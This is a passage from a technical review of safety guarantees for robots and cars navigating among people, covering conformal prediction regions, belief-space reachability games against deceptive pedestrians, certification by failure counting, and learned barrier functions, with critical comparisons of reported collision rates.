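The shape of the regions accounted for most of the improvement when people crossed the robot's route, but the new training helped more when people merged or sped up. In changed crowds, even the best policy collided in 13 to 24 per cent of runs, compared with about 2 per cent in familiar crowds, so updating the regions during the run did not make the robot safe.

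Average coverage can also hide a dangerous period, as the crossing crowd shows. For circles and predictions one step ahead, coverage was 88 per cent early in the run, fell to 52 per cent at one point, and was 91 per cent late.

### Why higher coverage can bring freezing back

Raising the coverage means choosing a larger past error as the radius, and the largest errors are often much larger than typical ones. The table shows how the robot's room changes when the same 5 per cent failure probability has to cover more people and more steps. The calculation assumes that prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres in each direction. As in the earlier calculation of free floor space, there are 0.2 people per square metre, and contact happens at 0.6 metres.

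| The 5 per cent covers | Coverage of each region | Fewest recordings | Radius (metres) | Free floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one step | 95% | 19 | 0.73 | 33% |
| One person, 20 steps | 99.75% | 399 | 1.04 | 19% |
| Ten people, 20 steps | 99.975% | 3,999 | 1.22 | 12% |

These regions still leave more room than the worst-case discs, which left 6 per cent of the floor free one second ahead. But at 0.55 people per square metre, the density at which the reactive robot in the cafeteria stopped moving forward, the regions in the first two rows would leave only about 5 per cent and 1 per cent of the floor free. Real prediction errors probably include more extreme values than a bell curve, so high coverage would require even larger regions.

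Huang and colleagues report the same problem in their system. High coverage can leave the planner with no permitted path, and the robot then follows its most recent workable plan. If it follows that plan beyond the period the predictions covered, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Coverage is not the probability of avoiding a collision

If the robot stays outside every region, it can hit a person only when a region fails to contain them. The probability of collision is therefore at most the probability of such a failure, and usually lower, because the person may have moved away from the robot or been far from its path. This is probably why Huang and colleagues saw little change in the success rate as coverage ranged from 82 to 96 per cent.

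High coverage also doesn't help if the robot enters the regions anyway. A learned policy may do this, as may a planner that only penalizes entering them. If a crowd leaves no other way through, the robot may have to enter a region or stop.

The two probabilities can also refer to different periods. If a robot has 95 per cent coverage at each step and misses are independent, it has a 64 per cent chance of at least one miss in 20 steps. "95 per cent coverage" could therefore mean a miss in one of every 20 runs or in one of every 20 steps, and the second can mean several misses in a single run.

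## Safety filters that count on what the robot will learn

The regions in the previous section reflect how wrong a predictor has been about people in general. A robot can also learn about the particular person in front of it, for instance by watching whether they slow down at the kerb. If it will soon know more, it doesn't have to prepare now for everything that person might do.

In the game between robot and pedestrian, the robot can react to where the person goes, but the range of actions allowed to the person never changes. The leader–follower method of Tian and colleagues narrows that range as the robot learns, but each calculation treats the current range as permanent. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) removes this limitation by including the robot's future learning in the game. Its robot can also move in ways that make the other person reveal more, whereas the robots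 that Bajcsy and colleagues studied learn only by watching.

### Adding the belief to the state

The main example is a self-driving car approaching a person who is crossing the road. The person may be on foot or riding a Segway, an electric two-wheeler that the rider stands on. The car treats each possibility as a hypothesis θ with its own range of actions W_θ. A pedestrian can cross at up to 2 metres per second, forwards or backwards, and a Segway rider at up to 8 metres per second, but only forwards.

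After each action w, the car updates its belief b in these hypotheses by the same Bayes' rule as before, b_new(θ) ∝ P(w | x, θ) · b_old(θ), where P(w | x, θ) is a bell curve centred on the middle of the range W_θ. The car then drops every hypothesis whose probability is below a threshold ε, and combines the ranges of those that remain:

Ŵ(x, b) = all actions that lie in W_θ(x) for some θ with b(θ) ≥ ε

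If later observations raise a dropped hypothesis's probability to ε, its actions return to the inferred set Ŵ. With ε at zero, the car never drops a hypothesis, and the method reduces to the ordinary worst-case game.

The safety value function now depends on the belief as well as the physical state:

V(x, b) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w in Ŵ(x, b) of V(x′, b′) }

The symbols x′ and b′ stand for the state and belief one step later. The person's action w changes both. It moves the person, and it also changes what the car believes and therefore which actions the car will allow for next. The worst case includes people who mislead the car on purpose, as long as each action they take is still plausible given what the car has seen. (Hu and colleagues also require the car to reach a goal, which adds a term to the equation.)

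### Why safety follows from the inference hypothesis

The guarantee rests on an assumption that Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis: at every step, the person's actual action lies in the inferred set Ŵ. Safety then follows step by step:

1. Suppose V(x, b) is zero or more. The margin g(x) is then not negative, so there is no collision now.
2. By the equation, the car has an action u that keeps V at zero or more for every w in Ŵ.
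3. By the inference hypothesis, the person's actual action is one of these, so V is still zero or more at the next step.
4. The same argument applies at the next step, and at every step after that.

The inference hypothesis assumes that before a person does something only one hypothesis can explain, the car will have seen enough evidence to give that hypothesis a non-negligible probability. The car's beliefs don't physically limit what the person can do, so a Segway rider can still accelerate when the car has inferred that they are on foot.

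### How a deceptive person delays learning or breaks the guarantee

The following example shows what can go wrong. Suppose both bell curves have a standard deviation of 2 metres per second, with the pedestrian's centred on zero and the rider's on 4 metres per second forwards. The car's initial belief in each is 50 per cent, and its threshold ε is 20 per cent.

If a rider moves forwards at exactly 2 metres per second, that speed is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the belief stays at 50–50. Because both hypotheses remain above the threshold, the car keeps allowing for 8 metres per second. This doesn't endanger anyone, but the car loses time, as it would in the ordinary worst-case game.

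It is more dangerous if the rider stands still, because after one time step the car's estimated probability of a Segway falls to 12 per cent. The car then allows for a speed of at most 2 metres per second. If the rider sets off at 8 metres per second, the action is outside the inferred set and the proof no longer applies. As with the pedestrian who turned back from the door, the estimate recovers more slowly the longer the rider has stood still. Lowering the threshold to 5 per cent would only make the car allow for a Segway for one more step.

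In this example, no movement within a pedestrian's range can raise the probability that the person is riding a Segway. A rider who stands still and then sets off at full speed therefore breaks the inference hypothesis. Waiting at the kerb before riding off is ordinary behaviour, so the hypothesis can fail even when nobody is trying to deceive the car.

The car can also act against deception. In one of Hu and colleagues' simulations, the person alternated between movements typical of a pedestrian and of a Segway rider. The car steered to one side, and the person stepped backwards to stay in its way. A rider could not have done that, so the car inferred that the person was on foot and too slow to cut it off. It then turned the other way and passed in front of the person.

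### Exact and learned versions

Hu and colleagues first tested a simplified version with five state variables, small enough to solve on a grid. The full version has 18: five for the car, two for the person's position, two for the probabilities of the two types, and nine for the probabilities of the person's nine possible destinations. That is far too many for a grid, so they trained neural networks by having a simulated car and a simulated adversary play against each other. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 trials in which the car hit the person or left the road.

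| Version | Simulated person | Belief-space policy | Worst-case policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 variables, grid | Obeys the inference hypothesis | 0 | 0 |
| 5 variables, grid | May break it | 3.3 | 0 |
| 18 variables, learned | Adversary that obeys it | 5.7 | 22.3 |
| 18 variables, learned | Adversary that may break it | 36.4 | 8.1 |
| 18 variables, learned | Adversary that ignores the car's belief | 1.0 | 7.4 |
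| 18 variables, learned | Heads imperfectly for a goal | 0.5 | 5.2 |

The grid results match the theory. When the inference hypothesis held, the belief-space policy never failed, and the car needed 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 for the worst-case policy. A simpler policy that ignored unlikely hypotheses without planning for their return failed in 3.1 per cent of trials. But when the person could break the inference hypothesis, the belief-space policy failed in 3.3 per cent of trials, compared with 3.7 for the simpler policy, so most of its extra safety depended on that hypothesis.

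In the learned version, an adversary free to break the hypothesis caused failures in more than a third of trials, over four times as many as with the worst-case policy. But the worst-case policy failed or ran out of time in 84 per cent of trials against the same adversary, usually because the car was still waiting after ten seconds.

Hu and colleagues also replaced Bayes' rule with a large neural network that predicts 64 possible paths for another car, which brought the state to 200 variables. They tested this on a single intersection, so the result mainly shows that training is possible at that size. Small deviations by the adversary could quickly and dramatically change the network's predictions, so a more capable predictor is not necessarily harder to deceive.

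### Using the robot's influence

In the Deception Game, the inferred set depends on what the person has done but not on what the robot is about to do. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) also takes the robot's plan into account. This addresses the source of conservatism that Trautman considered decisive in dense crowds, which is ignoring that people make way for the robot.

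The SLIDE method uses a neural network to predict several ways the person might move over the next second, given the robot's plan for the next two seconds. It discards the unlikely predictions and uses the lowest and highest actions in the rest as limits on the person's actions in the game. If the network predicts that the person will move aside for one plan but not for another, the robot can choose the first.

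Pandya and colleagues tested SLIDE in a simulation where a robot arm and a human arm reached for two mugs and two bottles. The person preferred whichever kind of object the robot wasn't going for, so the robot could head for a bottle and expect the person to take a mug. Over 1,000 trials, the robot using SLIDE took 1.9 seconds on average and collided in 1.9 per cent of trials. The same method without the robot's plan took 2.5 seconds and collided in 1.5 per cent, while a worst-case policy took 2.6 seconds and collided in 1.4 per cent. The differences in collision rate are small enough to be due to chance.

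Much of the gain in speed may come from better predictions when the robot and the person are not influencing each other. Including the robot's plan shrank the person's predicted range of actions by more than a third on average, but by only 5 to 8 per cent around the moments when the person changed goals.

The robot must also handle people who don't respond as expected. The collision rate was 1.8 per cent with a stubborn person who never changed goals, and rose to 3.8 per cent with a contrary person who went for whatever seemed to be the robot's goal. The contrary person sometimes acted outside the inferred set, so SLIDE's safety also depends on the inference hypothesis.

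### A thousand trials against an adversary

In *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (June 2026), Hu returns to the 18-variable example and uses the learned value function, V, in a safety filter. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* divides such a filter into three parts: a fallback policy that keeps the system safe, a monitor that judges each proposed action, and a rule for intervening. In Hu's filter, the car takes the action proposed by its ordinary driving policy if V would stay at or above a chosen level. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

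Hu compared this filter with one that considers only the physical state, in 1,000 trials against an adversarial opponent:

| Filter | Safe trials | Finished trials |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-space | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Physical-space | 77.7% | 37.6% |

"Finished" must include some unsafe trials, since more trials finished than were safe. It appears to mean only that the car didn't run out of time. The results match those of the Deception Game almost exactly, so they probably come from the same trials. If so, the opponent had to obey the inference hypothesis, and the car reached its goal safely in 94.1 per cent of trials with the belief-space filter and 15.4 per cent with the other.

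The worst-case filter was less safe even though it accounts for more of the person's possible actions. With an exact value function, this couldn't happen from any start that it correctly classifies as safe, because it would have a safe response to every action within the person's physical limits, including everything this opponent did.

But both filters are neural approximations, so neither has that guarantee. The worst-case game may be harder to learn, and some trials may have started in states from which no filter could guarantee safety against every action. On the exact grid, the worst-case policy never failed. Hu's result is good evidence that the belief-space filter works better in practice when both are learned this way, but it doesn't contradict the worst-case theorem.

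### Certifying a filter by counting failures

A learned value function may be wrong anywhere, so an engineer needs some other evidence that its safe set is safe. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, proposed a simple test. Draw N starting states at random from the learned safe set, simulate a run from each, and count the failures k. Then find the smallest p for which:

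Σ C(N, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summing over i from 0 to k

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer if each run fails with probability p. If that probability is tiny, the true failure rate is very unlikely to be as high as p. The engineer can then certify that at least a fraction 1 − p of starts are safe, with a probability of at most β that an unlucky sample made the certificate wrong.

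With β = 10⁻⁵, even 20,000 runs without a failure certify only 99.94 per cent. Each failure lowers the figure but doesn't invalidate the certificate, which was Lin and Bansal's main improvement on an earlier method that allowed no failures. With three simulated cars, accepting 99.974 per cent instead of 99.999 increased the certified volume of states by about 45 per cent. Lin and Bansal also proved that their certification test is equivalent to split conformal prediction.

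The certificate is therefore weaker than a regional bound. Like conformal coverage, it holds only on average, so the failures could all come from one small part of the safe set.

### Separating bad inference from a bad filter

Hu first applied this test to the whole learned safe set, in ten-second runs. Of 20,000 runs, 438 failed, so the test certifies at least 97.34 per cent of the set as safe at β = 10⁻⁵.

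Most failures occurred in runs where the inference was wrong. The opponent took at least one action outside the inferred set in 475 runs, and 338 of these (71 per cent) failed. Of the other 19,525 runs, 100 (about 0.5 per cent) failed.

Requiring a higher value of V everywhere can improve the certificate. Raising the level from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the certified share to 98.7 per cent, but it also excludes safe states where inference works well. Hu instead trained a classifier to predict, from the start of an encounter, whether inference would hold throughout. The trusted inference region is the part of the safe set where the classifier predicts that it will. In a separate test, the classifier rejected 4.67 per cent of starts and misclassified 0.92 per cent.

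When starts were drawn only from the trusted region, failures fell to 107 in 20,000 runs, which certifies 99.21 per cent at the same β. This method also rejected fewer encounters than raising the level of V did for the same certified share.

Inference was wrong in 101 of the 107 failures. The other six happened despite correct inference, compared with 100 in the first test. This is surprising because Hu trained the classifier to predict inference errors, not collisions. The classifier seems to have also excluded starts that were dangerous for other reasons, perhaps because people who are hard to predict are also often close to the car.

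### What the certificate does not cover

The certificate applies to one fixed, simulated adversary. Hu argues that people less aggressive than this adversary should cause no more failures, which is plausible for most of them. But in the Deception Game results, the same kind of policy failed in 0.5 to 36.4 per cent of trials, depending on the opponent. A new adversary trained specifically to exploit the certified filter might cause more failures than the one Hu used.

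*From Gambits to Assurances* (Hu, 2025) argued that statistical rates need to be combined with clear guarantees under agreed operating conditions. A car might avoid a fallen cyclist 99.9 per cent of the time only by always stopping and waiting for the cyclist to move. The 2026 method reduces unnecessary waiting, but its certificate is still a statistical rate. That rate, 99.21 per cent, applies to a single ten-second encounter, so with 100 such encounters a day against equally hostile people, the certificate would allow nearly 0.8 failures a day on average.

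Hu also assumes that the filter's interventions don't change the distribution of trajectories. This assumption causes the same problem here as it did for conformal regions. The simulated runs already include the opponent's reactions to the filter, so the assumption matters most outside the simulation, where people may react differently. Hu suggests extending the framework with methods such as the one by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues.

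The example has only one pedestrian. Each additional one, with the same hypotheses, would add 13 variables, two for position and 11 for beliefs. Ten pedestrians would bring the total to 135, fewer than the 200 that Hu and colleagues trained with, but a network trained with that many variables may not be accurate enough to certify. In their demonstrations with several cars, they treated only the nearest as the adversary. That approach leaves out collisions that several people can cause together.

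The filter also needs everyone's position. Paudel and Borquez (2026) apply the same idea to the robot's sensing in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*. They add the robot's position estimate and its uncertainty to the state, and let an opponent choose misleading measurements within a bound. Their guarantee limits the probability of failure at each instant, but not over a whole run.

Outside the trusted region, Hu's system either hands control to a human driver or switches to a more conservative filter, if one is certified for that state. A delivery robot has no driver, so it would probably stop instead, and it could freeze again whenever people became hard to predict.

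In *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026), a simulated racing drone tests more states around the edge of its certified region during flight, and enlarges the region if all the test runs succeed. If the drone is still outside the region, a separate controller steers it towards the nearest certified state. This keeps the drone moving, but the certificate doesn't cover the flight back to the region.

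## Learned policies and learned safety functions without a full proof

Hu's certificate covers whole encounters, but only against one simulated opponent. Many learned navigation systems have no certificate for the closed loop. Some have a narrower proof, such as one showing that the policy's next command stays within limits, which is easy to mistake for a proof that the robot won't collide.

### A safety term in the reward

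The simplest way to make a learned policy safer is to subtract points during training whenever the robot does something dangerous. The policy learns to weigh those lost points against rewards, such as the one for reaching the goal, so the penalty discourages unsafe actions but doesn't rule any out. This also applies to Yao and colleagues' policy, which learned to stay out of conformal regions.

*Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) compares such a penalty with a filter that corrects each command as the robot moves. Kim trained two policies to steer a simulated robot among moving obstacles. One had an ordinary navigation reward, and the other also lost points for breaking the safety condition the filter enforces. Kim ran each policy with and without the filter, for 500 episodes per condition at each crowd size. The table shows the percentage of episodes with a collision when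 there were 20 obstacles.

| Training reward | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| With safety term | 15.6 | 9.8 |

The filter cut collisions by more than a third for both policies. The safety term made less difference, and even the drop from 19.4 to 15.6 per cent could be due to chance. Kim calls a policy trained with this term "safety-informed", because nothing stops it from choosing an unsafe action.

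The filter didn't guarantee safety either, since about one episode in ten still ended in a collision. Kim suggests that the conditions for several obstacles can conflict, leaving no command that satisfies them all. The robot also updates its command only every tenth of a second, while the theory behind the filter assumes continuous control.

### A dense crowd with no proof at all

A well-designed reward can still produce a capable robot. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (March 2026) trained a policy with 11 to 16 simulated pedestrians in a 3-by-3-metre arena, then tested it with up to 21, or 2.3 per square metre. By the earlier calculation, a passively safe robot at that density could drive at 0.3 metres per second from only about two in a million positions.

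The training penalises the robot for coming close to people, even before contact. It scales this penalty down when many people are nearby, because otherwise the penalties in a dense crowd could outweigh the reward for reaching the goal.

According to the paper's abstract, the robot reached its goal in over 99 per cent of episodes and was almost never stationary. But with 21 pedestrians it reached the goal without touching anyone in only 86.4 per cent of episodes, so in roughly 13 per cent it bumped into at least one person and still reached the goal. ORCA, a rule-based method that assumes everyone shares the work of avoiding collisions, reached the goal without contact in 74.8 per cent of episodes, although it received every pedestrian's exact position and velocity.

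These trips were short, with starts and goals about 1.6 metres apart on average if they are spread evenly over the arena. If the risk per metre stays the same, a robot that completes 86.4 per cent of such trips without a collision would complete about 23 per cent of 16-metre trips without one.

One of the paper's own tests shows that an unproved policy can perform well and then fail suddenly when a few more pedestrians are added. The policy receives data only on a fixed number of the nearest pedestrians, sorted by distance. A version without this cap did exactly as well with up to 15 pedestrians, and at 15 it avoided collisions in 94.8 per cent of episodes. Its collision-free rate fell to 25.4 per cent with 17 pedestrians and 2 per cent with 21, when inputs that had always held placeholder values during training contained data on real pedestrians.

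### Proving limits on the next command

One way to learn more about a finished policy is to prove which commands it can give. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, do this in a method called VIA. Its training limits the average cost of the worst tenth of runs, where the cost mainly counts the steps that the robot spends within half a metre of an obstacle. After training, VIA checks the policy at each state along its recorded runs:

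1. It assumes that each of the policy's inputs, such as a laser distance reading, could be wrong by up to 0.01.
2. It uses Taylor models to bound the speed and turning commands that the network could give under those errors.
3. It picks nine commands from within the bounds, by combining the lowest, middle and highest speed with the lowest, middle and highest turning rate.
4. It simulates each command for one control interval. The state passes if the robot always stays more than 0.4 metres from every obstacle.

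Only the second step is a proof. The fourth step tests nine of infinitely many possible commands and doesn't cover what happens after the interval ends. He and colleagues acknowledge that this check doesn't prove the closed loop safe.

The sampling probably misses little, because the range of possible speeds was only about 0.019 metres per second wide, or two millimetres over a tenth of a second. The short look-ahead is a more serious problem, because a robot heading for an obstacle can pass the check at every state until it is nearly there.

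The check also takes 2.5 seconds per state on a server processor, so the robot can't use it while driving. To make the Taylor models work, He and colleagues had to keep the network small, with hidden layers of 26 units.

### Why a high pass rate does not rule out collisions

He and colleagues tested VIA in a simulated arena of 10 by 10 metres with eight stationary cylinders and no pedestrians. The robot reached its goal in 98.3 per cent of runs. The table compares VIA with two of the six other training methods: RCPO, which limits the average cost, and TD3, which has no safety limit.

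| Method | Collisions | Average cost | States that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIA | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |
| RCPO | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| TD3 | 15.0% | Not reported | 98.4% |

RCPO had a lower average cost than VIA, but fewer of its states passed the check. He et al. conclude that the check reveals risks that average cost misses. This is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. The standard deviation of the costs between training runs was about 1.5, so RCPO's advantage of 0.35 may not be real.

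The pass rate can mislead too. More of TD3's states passed than RCPO's, yet TD3 collided almost four times as often.

Even in VIA's runs that ended in a collision, 94.4 per cent of the states passed the check. The reported checking times imply an average run of about 90 states, so in a collision run of that length only about five would fail. A few bad states are enough for a crash but hardly affect the percentage.

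The same thing happened on a real robot. In 500 trials in a laboratory laid out like the simulation, collisions rose to 8 per cent, while the share of states that passed was almost unchanged at 99.2 per cent. He and colleagues take the stable share as a sign that the policy keeps its safety margins in the real world, but it also means the check gave no warning of the extra collisions. They attribute those collisions to difficulties such as sensor noise and delays in carrying out commands, and the check doesn't model those delays.

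### A learned function that cannot approve a visible collision

Like Hu's car, a robot can also keep its policy unchanged and learn a safety value function for a filter. Such a function could count a state inside an obstacle as safe. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Bojan Derajić's doctoral dissertation of October 2026, rules out that particular error.

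The idea follows from the definition of V as the smallest margin that will ever occur. The current margin g counts too, so V can't be larger than g. Derajić therefore writes the learned function as:

V̂(x) = g(x) − r(x), with r(x) ≥ 0

The robot computes g directly from the obstacles it has detected. The network supplies only the correction r, and its last layer can't output a negative number. If the robot is touching a detected obstacle, g is negative, so V̂ is negative too, however badly the network has learned.

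This construction doesn't help with states where a collision hasn't happened yet but is already unavoidable. For example, when the delivery robot is 30 centimetres from the wall and needs 50 centimetres to stop, g is 0.3, the correct r is 0.5, and V is −0.2. If the network outputs 0.2 instead, V̂ is 0.1, and the filter treats the state as safe although a crash is certain. The construction also doesn't help with people the sensors have missed.

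### From one pedestrian to fifteen

For crowds, Derajić solves the game between the robot and a single pedestrian on a grid, which takes about ten seconds. A network with 4,837 parameters then learns the correction in under six minutes. The method, which is also the subject of *CN-CBF* (2026), applies this network to every detected pedestrian and combines the results V̂₁, …, V̂ₘ as follows:

V̂ = −(1/β) · ln(exp(−βV̂₁) + … + exp(−βV̂ₘ))

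This smooth version of the minimum avoids abrupt changes when a different pedestrian becomes the main threat. It never exceeds the true minimum, so a state in contact with any detected pedestrian still counts as unsafe. It can be lower than the true minimum by up to ln(m)/β. With Derajić's setting of β = 4, two pedestrians with values of 0.1 metres each give −0.07, so the filter treats the state as unsafe even though it is safe from each pedestrian separately. But each value still accounts for only one pedestrian, so the formula can miss collisions that several pedestrians cause together.

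The pedestrian in the game walks at a constant speed of up to 1.2 metres per second and turns by at most 20 degrees per second. The turning limit keeps the unavoidable set small even though the robot, with a top speed of 1 metre per second, can't outrun the pedestrian. But a pedestrian turning at that rate needs nine seconds to turn round, and the one who suddenly turned back in the earlier example did it far faster.

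In the crowd simulations mentioned earlier, where pedestrians never avoid the robot, Derajić ran 100 scenarios for each crowd size. The robot had to keep moving at 0.25 metres per second or more, so it couldn't stop to avoid a collision. It reached its goal without a collision in about 95 per cent of scenarios with 5 pedestrians, 92 per cent with 10, and 82 per cent with 15. The best of the four other methods had a success rate of 64 per cent with 15 pedestrians.

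One of those methods learned from whole scenes with several moving obstacles, which should let it account for their combined effect. It needed about 35 hours of computation and training in a comparable setting but did worse at every crowd size. Derajić suggests that its training scenes may have covered too few of the possible situations, though the two systems also differ in other ways.

Derajić gives three likely reasons for the failures in the densest crowd:

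- Several pedestrians may have closed off every escape route together.
- Some pedestrians turned more sharply than the game allows.
- The robot detected pedestrians only within 3.3 metres. At full closing speed, this leaves about 1.1 seconds before their centres are 0.8 metres apart, which the test counts as a collision.

The experiments don't show how many failures each of these caused.

Another method in the dissertation doesn't use a grid, so it isn't limited to about six dimensions. It estimates V at sampled states by searching over sequences of extreme commands, such as full braking or full steering. Across 15 systems with up to 13 state variables, it wrongly approved less than 1.2 per cent of states on average. Its estimates of V rely on simulated runs of limited length. The method also doesn't model an opponent, so on its own it doesn't cover pedestrians who choose how to move.

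### Candidate barriers and valid ones

Derajić calls the learned functions "barrier candidates", a distinction that Kim considers crucial. A barrier function h is zero or more in the region where the robot is supposed to stay. The filter allows only commands that keep h from falling too fast near the edge of that region. This works if the robot always has such a command:

max over u of ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γh(x), wherever h(x) ≥ 0

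Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and γ sets how quickly the robot may approach the edge. A function that excludes collisions is only a candidate barrier until someone shows that the inequality holds everywhere in the region, within the motors' real limits.

Distance to the wall fails this test for a robot that can't stop instantly, because the distance is still positive at 30 centimetres, when the crash is already certain. Kim argues that many papers skip this check and so prove only that a robot is safe if some controller can keep it safe.

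Experiments can hide the gap if the simulated robot has no inertia. Kim tested robots among ten randomly placed round obstacles. A robot that follows velocity commands instantly never collided, even with a rule that checks only one step ahead. A robot that has to accelerate and brake collided in 87 to 93 per cent of trials with a similar rule. With a barrier filter, the same robot never collided at cautious settings but collided in up to 82 per cent of trials at aggressive ones. Kim adds that even the settings with no collisions aren't proved valid.

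Derajić likewise doesn't prove the inequality for the learned functions, and when the filter's condition can't be met, the filter relaxes it. In one run on a real delivery robot, V̂ briefly fell below zero as a pedestrian passed. There was no contact, because the required distance included a buffer.

### Four results that cannot be ranked

The table summarises what each approach proves and how it performed. "Success" means reaching the goal without a collision. The numbers come from different tests, so they don't show which approach is best.

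| Work | What is proved | Pedestrian model | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Limits on the next command under small sensing errors | None, only stationary cylinders | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| Derajić | Contact with a detected obstacle never counts as safe | Limited speed and turning in the game; 15 people who ignore the robot in the test | 82% | At most 18% |
| *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* | Nothing | 21 people who follow fixed rules | 86.4% | About 13% |
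| Kim, safety term and filter | Nothing, because the barrier is unverified | 20 moving obstacles | 90.2% | 9.8% |

The highest success rate comes from the only test without moving obstacles. The pedestrians' behaviour could also change the ranking. Derajić's pedestrians never make way for the robot, while *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* doesn't say whether its pedestrians avoid the robot, and Kim doesn't describe how the obstacles move. Derajić's robot also can't stop, whereas Kim's can stop instantly.
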